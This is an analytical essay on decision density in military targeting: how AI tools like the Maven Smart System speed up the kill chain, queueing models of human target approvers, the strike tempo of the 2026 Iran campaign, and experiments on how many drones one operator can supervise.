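# Decision density in military crises: human operators, computer summaries and informed judgement

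## How military decisions came to pass through computers

Armed forces have used computers since the 1950s to gather information, work out options and aim weapons. Over the decades, computers have become more directly involved in decisions. Today, an officer who approves an air strike or orders a ship to fire at an approaching aircraft often works from a software summary of sensor data and reports, without ever seeing the target. The summary may be a symbol on a map, a score, a ranked list or a few lines of text.

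This arrangement may require people to make more decisions than they have time to think through, and they may know too little about each case for their approval to mean much. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) raises both concerns in a passage on warfare. It argues that as sensors multiply and AI systems digest the data they collect, people will find it harder to make well-informed decisions fast enough, and militaries will come under pressure to hand control to machines. *Meaningful human command* (2023) argues more simply that if decisions in war speed up and human cognition does not, awareness and understanding must suffer, and moral and legal responsibility with them. That holds only if people have to do their thinking in real time. They can also decide beforehand, as the paper itself proposes with its "advance control directives".

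Having too many decisions to make and knowing too little about each are hard to separate in practice, because software helps one person get through more cases largely by showing less of each. Easing the first problem can therefore make the second worse.

"Decision density" is a loose name for the first problem and seems to have no settled definition. The closest to one appears in *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), a Quillette opinion piece in favour of autonomous weapons. It objects that if a human must approve every target, the war has to run slowly enough "not to throw too many decisions at the authorizing person in the same second". Based on that passage, decision density from here on means the number of decisions that a situation demands of one decision-maker per unit of time.

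### One decision, from sensor to commander

If a drone films a truck parked beside a warehouse, the camera may produce hours of video that nobody will watch in full. Image-recognition software therefore goes through the frames first and marks whatever it classes as a vehicle. This sorting largely determines what a human analyst will look at. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to do this work. According to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, Maven used deep learning, a technique in which software learns patterns from examples, to pick out Islamic State targets in drone imagery and pass them to human decision-makers.

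The analyst compares the truck with other reports and judges what it is. Software may already have scored how well the truck fits a known pattern. The finding then goes to the staff, the officers who prepare decisions for a commander. By then, hours of film have become one entry with a location, a label and perhaps a level of confidence.

The staff work out which weapon to use, when, and at what risk to people nearby. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Guetlein (2005), a US Air Force major writing at the Naval War College, described how planners spent countless hours estimating what a blast would do to the buildings around the impact point, then combined the results with population figures to project casualties. Guetlein expected machines to run hundreds of such calculations in real time. Software that can do so can also rank the options and recommend one. The commander receives the recommendation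 with a short summary, and approves it, refuses it or asks for more.

Everyone along this path works from what the previous step passed on. If the software didn't mark a second vehicle, or took the warehouse's label from an old record, the summary may give the commander no reason to ask about it.

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main software for combining intelligence and preparing targets, and it now brings much of this path into one program. The original project helped analysts with their first look at the film, and the current system also helps staff turn a finding into a proposed strike. People still approve the strikes, but they get much of their information about a case through the same software that sends them the proposal.

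### The kill chain and the decision loop

Militaries call the whole sequence the kill chain. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* summarizes it as detecting, targeting and striking threats. Guetlein's version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing something that might matter, and fixing means establishing exactly where it is. Tracking keeps it in view. Targeting means choosing a weapon and deciding to use it, engaging is the strike, and assessing means checking the result, which may start the chain again.

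Planners have long wanted to shorten this chain. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* traces the idea of joining sensors and weapons into fast networks to the "reconnaissance-strike complex" of Soviet planners in the 1980s, and follows it through a series of later American names. Guetlein thought autonomous weapons could cut the chain from hours to minutes and eventually to seconds, though he conceded that the people fighting already had more information than they could process. He concluded that the human in the loop would become the weakest link, and that commanders would one day have to let the weapons operate without one. His paper is advocacy and assumes that the necessary technology exists, but it does identify human decision-making as the step that comes under strain when the others get faster.

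A second model describes the same activity from the commander's side. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, divided it into four phases: observe, orient (make sense of what one has observed), decide and act. Acting changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. Soldiers call this the OODA loop. The side that completes it faster can act before its opponent has finished responding to the previous move, which is why speed matters so much in this model.

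Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that automation will greatly speed up observation, orientation and action, while the decision phase will still need human judgement and professional experience. In an invented example, a staff needs fifty minutes to prepare each case and the commander needs ten to decide it, so the commander keeps up easily. If software cuts preparation to five minutes, cases arrive twice as fast as the commander can decide them, and the backlog grows by six an hour. The commander can then think less about each case, share the work, or delegate some decisions to a machine.

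Simonetti and Tripodi describe how the German army before the Second World War coped with faster and wider battles by delegating authority. A superior set the aim, and junior leaders chose how to reach it. Modern networks encourage centralisation instead, because they let a distant headquarters watch events live and intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the chain of command above the 1st Marine Division followed its advance from afar. In Afghanistan, the commander of the whole theatre often held the authority to approve targets for squad or platoon operations. Decision density can therefore rise without any increase in the number of decisions in a war, because fewer people are making them. Simonetti and Tripodi add that senior leaders may come to treat an AI adviser as an "all-seeing oracle" and stop consulting the experienced staff who might have questioned it.

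### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the human's place

A decision support system gathers data, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. In *Decision Support Systems*, Tolk and Kunde (2010) describe how the German army understood such systems around the turn of the century, and use a NATO guide's division of decisions into three kinds. In a simple decision, "to know is to decide", because the facts leave no real alternative to weigh. An automatable decision is similar, except that the facts are not yet available, so planners can prepare a response for each possible outcome. Complex decisions belong to the human decision-maker, and software can only assist. The intention is for machines to handle the first two kinds so that people are free for the third.

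Tolk and Kunde point out that the available methods worked best on routine, well-defined problems, whereas commanders most needed help with unique ones under uncertainty. Taking away the easy cases also leaves people with fewer decisions, but harder ones on average. Somebody still has to judge which cases are easy. Deciding how to respond to a missile heading for a ship may be fairly simple, but deciding whether to strike a building that was a barracks some years ago is not, although it can look simple on a screen.

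Autonomous weapons do more than support human decisions. Directive 3000.09, the US policy on such weapons, defines them as systems that can choose and attack targets by themselves after someone has switched them on, according to Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025). A targeting program such as Maven falls outside that definition as long as a person approves each strike, no matter how much of the earlier work the software has done.

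Three phrases describe where the human stands, and Simonetti and Tripodi take their definitions from the defence analyst Paul Scharre:

- **In the loop:** the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person before it continues.
- **On the loop:** the machine carries on by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine carries on by itself and nobody can intervene.

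The American Security Project gives Project Maven as an example of the first. Its example of the second is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, when the crew runs it in autonomous mode. Quillette notes that the Aegis naval air-defence system and the Patriot missile battery meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon when they are set to automatic. The labels therefore describe how a machine is being used, which a crew under pressure can change with a switch.

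The labels also indicate only whether a person can approve or stop an action, not whether that person has the time or knowledge to do so sensibly. Someone who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as in the loop, but if automatic approval would have produced the same outcome, the human has in effect been removed. In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) makes a related criticism of American policy, arguing that it focuses too much on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. He wants the policy to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement, including commanders' decisions about whether to use the weapon at all.

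### Adams's forecast of 2001

Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, made an early and full argument that war would outpace humans' ability to direct it. His article, *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001), appeared in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College.

He starts from "human space", Robert J. Bunker's term for the part of the battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses. For most of history, war stayed inside it. Even gunpowder only improved people's ability to throw things at enemies they could see and hear. With radar, crews began to fire at green images on a tube. Cruise missiles then took over missions that had needed a crew. The Phalanx, in service well before anyone spoke of an AI revolution in war, could carry out nearly the whole kill chain without human help. It could search for a target, evaluate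 it, track it, engage it and check the kill.

Adams then predicts that new military systems will be "too fast, too small, too numerous", and that they will produce a battlefield too complicated for people to manage. Later writers repeat this sentence, and the roboticist Arkin quotes it under Adams's name. Paul Mann summarised more of the reasoning in *Aviation Week* that December, in a report that I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum. On this account, the root cause is automated information systems. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that technology could only equip the warrior and never replace him, Adams answered that computers had not begun to approach their theoretical limits. He expected weapons to become, in practice, "intelligence agents" that would seek out and analyse targets, help with the decision to attack, release munitions and report the results. The difference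 between helping with that decision and making it, he argued, "is a matter of programming".

Adams's argument depends mostly on this last step, which is also the most useful for judging what role remains for people. Adams expected weapons to work "increasingly without meaningful human intervention", but did not say how far this would go. If only programming separates assistance from decision, people still choose the program and could choose differently. They are under pressure not to, because the enemy may choose speed. This is presumably why Adams thought technology was leading to "a place where we may not want to go" but probably could not avoid.

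The forecast also fails to distinguish between two reasons why decisions can come too fast for humans. Nobody can deliberate over a missile that will hit in seconds, because of the weapon's speed. But if officers have only a minute to consider a building that will still be there tomorrow, that is largely because of how many targets their command wants to strike that day, which is a matter of policy.

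Adams's account has a mixed record so far. He pointed to the Senate Armed Services Committee's goals from 2000, which were for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The committee also set aside $246.3 million to speed the work, but the US military met neither goal on time. The information systems came much closer to what he described. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran and in Operation Absolute Resolve, the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro. ARI concludes that the most urgent issue is now the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military work, rather than autonomy as such. People still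 formally make the final decision, but software now handles the steps before it.

Whether people can keep their place in military decisions during a more intense war is disputed. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that teaming humans with AI, a popular vision of the future, will almost certainly fail in high-intensity warfare. It illustrates the problem with an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which a chocolate factory's conveyor belt runs faster than Lucy and Ethel can wrap the sweets. Johnson (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably or safely even complement human beings in understanding a strategic situation, let alone replace them. The two positions could both be right, since the first concerns the pace of combat and the second the quality of judgement. In that case, a commander would have to rely on a human who is too slow and a machine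 that does not understand the situation.

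## What decision density means and how to measure it

Decision density was defined earlier as the number of decisions demanded of one person per unit of time, but that definition leaves open some choices about how to count. A case counts when it arrives, whether or not anyone gets to it, so an officer who receives fifty requests in an hour and answers forty-five faces a density of fifty decisions per hour. Each case that could have its own answer counts separately, so a commander who approves a list of thirty buildings with one click faces thirty decisions. A figure for a whole army has to be divided by the number of people making decisions, which published figures usually leave out.

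### Tempo, data volume, complexity and time pressure

Tempo is the speed at which a single case moves along the kill chain. War on the Rocks traces the modern American interest in tempo to General John Jumper of the US Air Force, who in the late 1990s wanted aircraft to hit newly found targets in under ten minutes, when anything under an hour was still considered good. More recently, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first exercise, in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a satellite image and the team passed its position to a Marine missile unit. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, that handover took 743 minutes, and the corps later cut it to less than one. Tempo rose more than seven hundredfold, but nobody had more decisions to make, because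 there was only one tank to strike.

Slow processes can also have high decision density. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how American planners start work on a day's air sorties 72 hours ahead. The officer who approves that day's target list may still have hundreds of entries to get through.

Data volume is also different from decision density. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Maven installation at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. It also cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Imagery that nobody reviews requires no decisions. Software that marks every vehicle in the imagery reduces the amount people have to review, but someone must then judge each mark, so the software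 can increase decision density.

Complexity is how much someone must weigh to make a single decision. Deciding whether to strike a headquarters next to a hospital is complex, and may take longer than forty simple checks on whether a truck has moved in the past hour. War Room treats volume, pace and complexity as separate burdens that compound one another. This seems right, because a complex decision needs more time and high density reduces the time available for it.

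Time pressure is the gap between the time a decision needs and the time allowed for it. High decision density usually causes it, since someone handling sixty cases an hour can spend at most a minute on each on average. But time pressure can also be extreme when density is very low, as when a president has a few minutes to make a single decision about whether to launch nuclear weapons. An officer who has to approve 300 targets in a twelve-hour shift gets 25 cases an hour, or 2.4 minutes for each, even if none of the targets is urgent. A second approver or a shorter list would help the officer but not the president, who needs earlier warning or a policy settled in advance.

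Real cases are not always this easy to classify. War Room quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, an AI system that proposed targets in Gaza, and who spent 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens of them every day". Even ninety targets at that rate take only half an hour, so the number of targets alone can't explain the 20 seconds. Either the officer had a lot of other work, or somebody had decided that 20 seconds was enough. Another user of the system said 36,000 targets were waiting, but that is the size of a backlog and doesn't show how quickly anyone had to deal with them, so it doesn't measure decision density.

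### The arithmetic of queues

Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, shows what a given density does to the person facing it. It needs three inputs:

- the arrival rate, or how many cases come in per hour;
- the average time a decision takes;
- the number of people deciding.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the utilisation, the share of the deciders' time that the cases take up. If it is above 100 per cent, the deciders cannot get through all the cases.

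Suppose one approver takes 80 seconds per case on average and can therefore handle 45 an hour. Cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. The approver's spare capacity is the number of cases they could handle per hour minus the number that arrive. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in hours, is 1 divided by the spare capacity.

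| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33% | 2 minutes | 0.5 |
| 30 | 67% | 4 minutes | 2 |
| 40 | 89% | 12 minutes | 8 |
| 42 | 93% | 20 minutes | 14 |
| 44 | 98% | 60 minutes | 44 |
| 50 | 111% | no stable average | grows by 5 an hour |

Going from 30 arrivals an hour to 42 adds 40 per cent to the work and makes the delay five times as long. Going from 42 to 44 triples that delay. At 50 an hour, about sixty cases are still undecided at the end of a twelve-hour shift and are left for the next one.

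The delay rises long before the approver reaches capacity because cases arrive unevenly. If one came exactly every 86 seconds and took exactly 80, none would wait. When arrivals are random, some cases come in clusters and a line forms, and the approver cannot use idle time from earlier lulls to clear it. At 30 cases an hour, the approver has room for fifteen more and soon clears the line. At 42 there is room for only three more, so the next cluster often arrives before the line has cleared. A staff officer who looks only at the averages will see that the approver is free for 7 per cent of the day and may conclude that there is no problem.

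How much the cases differ also matters. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a classical formula to people who review the output of AI tools. The average wait before anyone opens a case is the product of three factors:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average handling time

Here ρ is the utilisation, and c² is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its average, so it is zero if every case takes equally long. In the example c² is 1, and at 42 arrivals an hour the wait is 14 × 1 × 80 seconds, or nearly 19 minutes. (The table's 20 minutes include the handling.) If every case took exactly 80 seconds, the wait would halve. If a few very long cases among many short ones raised c² to 4, the wait would be 47 minutes, even though the average handling time would still be 80 seconds.

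This is how a tool that saves time can make a queue longer, an effect that Bartolucci and Vivo call the "variance wedge". Suppose software cuts the review of each case to 40 seconds, but one case in twenty turns out to be wrong and comes back for another twelve minutes of work. The average work per case falls from 80 seconds to 76. But at 42 arrivals an hour, the average wait rises from 19 minutes to 26, because other cases wait behind the long ones.

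Bartolucci and Vivo have offices in mind, where a mistake comes back as a complaint or a bug report and takes up the same team's time. In military targeting, a wrongly approved target does not normally return to the queue, because a strike has destroyed it. Such mistakes therefore don't lengthen the queue, and a commander who judges the process by its delays gets no warning of them.

### How well the model fits people

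In *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, US Navy researchers DiVita, Morris and Osga (2005) tested a queueing model of an air-defence operator. Software on the operator's workstation posts tasks as icons, and the operator works through them. The researchers compared the model's predictions with what the operator did and found the model effective. The study covered only one position in a team, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

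They had to change the textbook model in two ways. First, operators with no tasks study the tactical map, so a new task has to wait until they look back. In the simplest form of the model, this adds the average time they spend looking away to every delay. If the approver in the example turns to other work for three minutes at a time, the 4-minute delay becomes 7 minutes and the 20-minute delay becomes 23.

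Tasks also have priorities. Suppose that 14 of the 42 hourly cases are urgent and go to the front of the line, though the approver finishes the current case first. The formulas that DiVita and colleagues derive then give an average wait of less than 2 minutes for urgent cases and 27 minutes for the rest. The average over all cases is still nearly 19 minutes, because priority only moves the delay from some cases to others. A commander may want this, but it means that the person or software labeling the cases determines which ones can become outdated while they wait.

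DiVita and colleagues admit to being on "shakier ground" in assuming that tasks arrive at a constant average rate. In their scenarios, the rate varied over time. It would presumably vary far more in a crisis, so a daily average can hide the hours in which an approver falls far behind.

The more serious difficulty is that the time per decision isn't fixed. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues (2022)* models an operator who can examine each task closely or superficially, and whose speed also depends on stress and workload. People under pressure can keep the queue short by looking less carefully. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this is the rational response if the aim is to limit total delay, since every extra minute on one case delays all the cases behind it.

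How much accuracy an approver loses by hurrying depends on how accuracy grows with review time. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the first moments of checking catch the most errors and that each further moment catches fewer. In an invented example, 20 per cent of proposals are wrong, including 2 per cent of all proposals that are wrong in ways no review would reveal, and each minute of review halves the remaining detectable errors. A two-minute review then leaves 6.5 per cent of cases wrong, and a one-minute review leaves 11 per cent. An approver who goes from thirty two-minute reviews an hour to sixty one-minute reviews doubles the output but lets through 6.6 wrong cases an hour instead of about 2.

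*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues (2010)* uses a different, S-shaped curve, taken from models of human choice between two options. With more time on a case, accuracy barely improves at first, then climbs quickly, then levels off. A very short look is therefore nearly worthless, and an overloaded operator may do better to skip some cases and examine the others properly. Which curve describes target approval is an empirical question. Under either curve, a short queue doesn't show that an operator has coped with a high decision density.

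### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) partly breaks down the larger figure, using a White House accounting of 8 April: over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. The count doesn't cover the whole operation, which the Pentagon says ended on 5 May (LaPorta, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*).

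A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. One person approving them all without sleep would have had 86 seconds for each, roughly the same as the overworked approver in the table. Giving each target a 30-minute review would have taken 500 hours of work on the first day. That would have required 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 63 people in three shifts. In practice, 21 would be too few, because they would be busy 99 per cent of the time and a backlog would form whenever several cases arrived close together. With 25 on duty, there would be some slack.

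Over the 38 days, the average was 342 targets a day. One approver would have had a little over four minutes for each target, and reviewing each for half an hour would have required eight people working at once. The first day was about three times as dense as the average, which is a reason to distrust any density figure given without the period it covers.

The strike count understates the number of decisions, because several decisions, usually by different people, go into each target before anyone fires, and because the count leaves out targets that officers considered and rejected. But planners surely prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, when they had weeks or months to think. The 72-hour planning cycle for air sorties alone would have put much of the work before the first bomb. The 86 seconds may therefore be nothing like the time anyone actually spent on a target.

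These accounts also do not give the number of approvers. Klare writes only that officers "supposedly review every target". Without that number, nobody can calculate the campaign's decision density. A command that promises a certain standard of review can use the same calculation in reverse to work out how many people it needs.

Several other numbers from the campaign describe the software rather than the people. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 with them. Working around the clock, one person approving 5,000 targets a day would have about 17 seconds for each, and half-hour reviews would require 105 people at a time. But 5,000 is the system's capacity, and a command need not use all of it.

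Manson says the speed is eroding people's ability to cross-check, whereas CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour. The CSIS view has some merit. It quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, that means software could have raised their output about 33-fold by eliminating the gathering, without reducing the time spent on each analysis. CSIS estimates that the first day's total in Iran was ten times what had been possible before Maven, which is well within that limit.

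The same article, however, cites an unnamed official in Manson's book who credits language models with a further fivefold gain in speed. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold, and a staff of unchanged size would have to give each case less thought than before. Cukor was surely speaking loosely, so the exact threshold is unreliable, but there must be some point beyond which staff can only go faster by thinking less about each case.

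### A thousand decisions an hour

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that US Army leaders hope to use Maven to help firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour. These include decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. Probasco and her team interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps and watched one of its exercises, and she presents the thousand as an aspiration. By the time of the study, the corps had shown that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000.

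Reports often run the two figures together, but Probasco does not say that 20 people would make the thousand decisions. Army Times, citing her study, describes the goal as helping "a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". That is a very different thing from firing units making them:

| Who decides | Decisions per person per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |
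| Twenty people, sharing equally | 50 | 72 seconds |
| A hundred people, sharing equally | 10 | 6 minutes |

A commander with 3.6 seconds per decision could do little more than watch the list go by. If twenty people shared the work, each would get 50 cases an hour, like the approver in the earlier example who can handle only 45. With a hundred people, each would have six minutes per decision, and the goal would begin to look like ordinary staff work.

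The goal also covers "dismissing" targets. If 900 of the thousand were obvious non-targets that took 20 seconds each, twenty people would have nine minutes for each of the other hundred. The goal would then be much less alarming, provided the 900 really were obvious. Probasco doesn't say how the thousand would divide between obvious non-targets and harder cases.

### Which decisions people can share

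Where adding people works, it works very well. If cases arrive at 50 an hour and one approver can't keep up, the backlog keeps growing. A second approver taking cases from the same list almost eliminates the wait and brings the average time to a decision down to just under two minutes.

This works only if the cases are independent and the deciders apply the same standard. Checking whether an image shows a launcher, or whether coordinates match a building, meets both conditions fairly well. So does matching a weapon to a target, as long as there are enough weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that users of the new decision support systems can arrange steps in parallel or in sequence. Tasks like these suit a parallel arrangement.

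Other decisions are harder to make well when a staff divides them. Suppose a force has twenty long-range missiles and three officers approve strikes separately. If each approves ten good targets, together they have promised thirty missiles, so somebody has to see the whole list. The same goes for two units that want to use the same airspace, and for limits on escalation or civilian harm, because twenty strikes that each look acceptable may add up to a campaign that no one would have approved. A third group of decisions stays with one person because law or policy requires it, as with a president's authority over nuclear weapons.

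When every case must pass through one authority, hiring more staff below that point only makes cases arrive faster. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, propose giving machines the tasks that human speed now limits, while keeping direct human control at the moment of decision. This is an attractive division of responsibility, but they don't work out how many cases would reach the human decision-maker.

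At the first day's rate in Iran, 21 reviewers could each spend half an hour per target and send the results to one commander for approval. The reviewers would have time to think, but the commander would still get a case every 86 seconds and have to rely on their summaries. If the reviewers approved routine targets and the commander took only one case in ten, the commander would have about 14 minutes for each, but someone else, or the software, would then be deciding which cases are routine.

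## How many decisions a human operator can handle

Arithmetic alone can't show whether a commander who gets a case every 86 seconds uses that time well. Experiments on attention and workload help, but people use them to support three different claims. There is good evidence that overloaded people slow down and that their decisions get worse. The evidence is mixed for the most worrying claim, that they stop noticing the decline and so won't ask for help or a slower pace.

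### Memory and attention

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind while thinking. Horvitz and Barry reviewed the classic findings on its limits in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), as part of their work on displays for Space Shuttle flight controllers. George Miller concluded in 1956 that people can consider only five to nine "chunks" at once, where a chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as one unit. Waugh and Norman's 1965 study put the limit at two in distracting surroundings. People also process information mostly in sequence, so they slow down as the amount of information grows and speed up when someone filters out the irrelevant part.

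These findings describe a limit on what can go into one decision, but give little indication of how many decisions a person can make in an hour. A strike proposal may include seven items: a location, a type of building, a source, the source's age, a weapon, a casualty estimate and a school nearby. In a noisy operations room, an officer may be able to compare only two of them at a time.

Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. He reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more after that. Someone who spends a night watching a machine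 that nearly always works is in much the same position, so very low decision density is a problem too.

### The fan-out formula

The most direct research on how much one person can handle comes from studies of drone operation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues noted in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007) that a Predator still needed a crew of two. The Pentagon wanted to reverse that ratio so that one person could control several drones.

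In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define "fan-out" as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. It depends on how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long the operator then needs to correct it (interaction time).

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a drone can fly for ten minutes on its own and then needs two minutes of attention. During the ten minutes, the operator can attend to five other drones for two minutes each. The fan-out is 12/2, or six.

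Olsen and Goodrich point out that neither quantity is fixed. An operator who distrusts a robot intervenes sooner, which shortens the neglect time. Interaction takes longer as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. At some point, adding another robot no longer improves performance. Olsen and Wood tested this idea in *Fan-out* on a simulated search task. Performance levelled off at about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which found other tasks with no such plateau.

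An operator with six drones would also have no spare time, and by the earlier queue arithmetic a line forms well before that point. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That limit would allow four drones in the example. If it also holds for the approver in the previous section, who can handle at most 45 cases an hour, the sensible load is about 31 an hour.

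### Waiting for the operator's attention

The original formula assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell observe that a vehicle may have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

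With no waiting, this gives the same answer as before. But suppose each drone in the example waits one minute in line and another two before the operator notices it. The fan-out becomes 10/5 + 1, or three, half the original figure. The operator could still have six drones in the air, but some would be circling uselessly or flying into danger.

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated drones in service. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with thirteen. The participants used four versions of the planning software, three people to a version:

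- a table of text;
- a graphic timeline;
- a timeline that also recommended changes to the schedule;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, estimated capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest fall was for the version that fired by itself, where operators still lost track of what their drones needed despite having so little left to do.

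This is a loss of situation awareness, which researchers usually divide into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Too much work can cause it, and so can boredom when automation does the work. In the harder session, the people whose software recommended schedule changes struggled most. They fixated on conflicts that the software predicted for later and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. With only three people per version, the comparison is weak evidence. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a recommendation also takes attention and the operator has to decide whether to follow it.

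Operators spend part of the interaction time remembering what a drone was doing, but Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this part separately. In a laboratory study, *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (Rogers and Monsell, 1995), people alternated between classifying letters and classifying digits. Each switch added roughly a fifth of a second, and time to prepare reduced the delay without removing it. A delay that short would hardly matter to a targeting officer, but picking up the details of a half-considered strike surely takes much longer than switching between such trivial tasks. How much longer is unclear.

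### More vehicles, fewer decisions for each

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared simulator studies to see how an operator's capacity changes with automation. In all the drone studies, software kept the aircraft stable. The studies differed mainly in what the operator still had to do.

| What was left to the operator | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|
| Navigation and the whole mission | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot or automatic alerts | 2 |
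| Mainly approving or changing plans that software proposed | 4–5 |
| Setting goals for missiles or munitions that navigated themselves | 8–12 |

The twelve were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly fast and only one way, leaving little time or fuel to change plans. One person could handle more of them because each required fewer decisions. Most of the studies also relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. A model that counted missed targets and delays against performance predicted that an operator would do best with two to four drones and significantly worse with more than about five.

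Newer experiments have reached much larger numbers in a similar way. The roboticist Julie Adams (not the Adams of the 2001 forecast) studied a swarm built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At a field exercise in November 2021, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed swarms of up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus up to 100 simulated vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can. Its workload estimates, based on measures such as heart rate and speech, showed overload in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 readings.

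Only two commanders took part, and both had helped to develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so a model estimated the visual part of their workload. More importantly, the commanders did not steer the vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that they selected a "play" and made small adjustments, like a quarterback. A hundred robots carrying out one play may be less work for a commander than four drones with four separate problems.

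The same caution applies to the best evidence that the number of drones doesn't matter. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots from the delivery company Wing, which collaborated on the study. Each spent an hour supervising about 30 simulated drones and another hour supervising about 76 on average. Workload did not differ significantly between the two hours and generally stayed in the normal range. The researchers conclude that this debunks the theory that more drones mean worse performance. US civil rules still allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver (*GURU*, 2026).

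It is evidence against any fixed limit on vehicles per person, but Wing's drones dealt with most problems themselves. The pilot mainly watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and paused the whole operation if necessary, which takes about the same number of decisions for 76 drones as for 30. Every pilot also supervised the smaller fleet first, so practice may have hidden some of the added strain. Even so, pilots were often slow to notice a weather warning already on the screen.

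*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave operators more to do. Six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, in seven-minute sessions. Some drones lost their GPS signal and needed rescuing. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
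| Awareness of the drones' status (score) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (score) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

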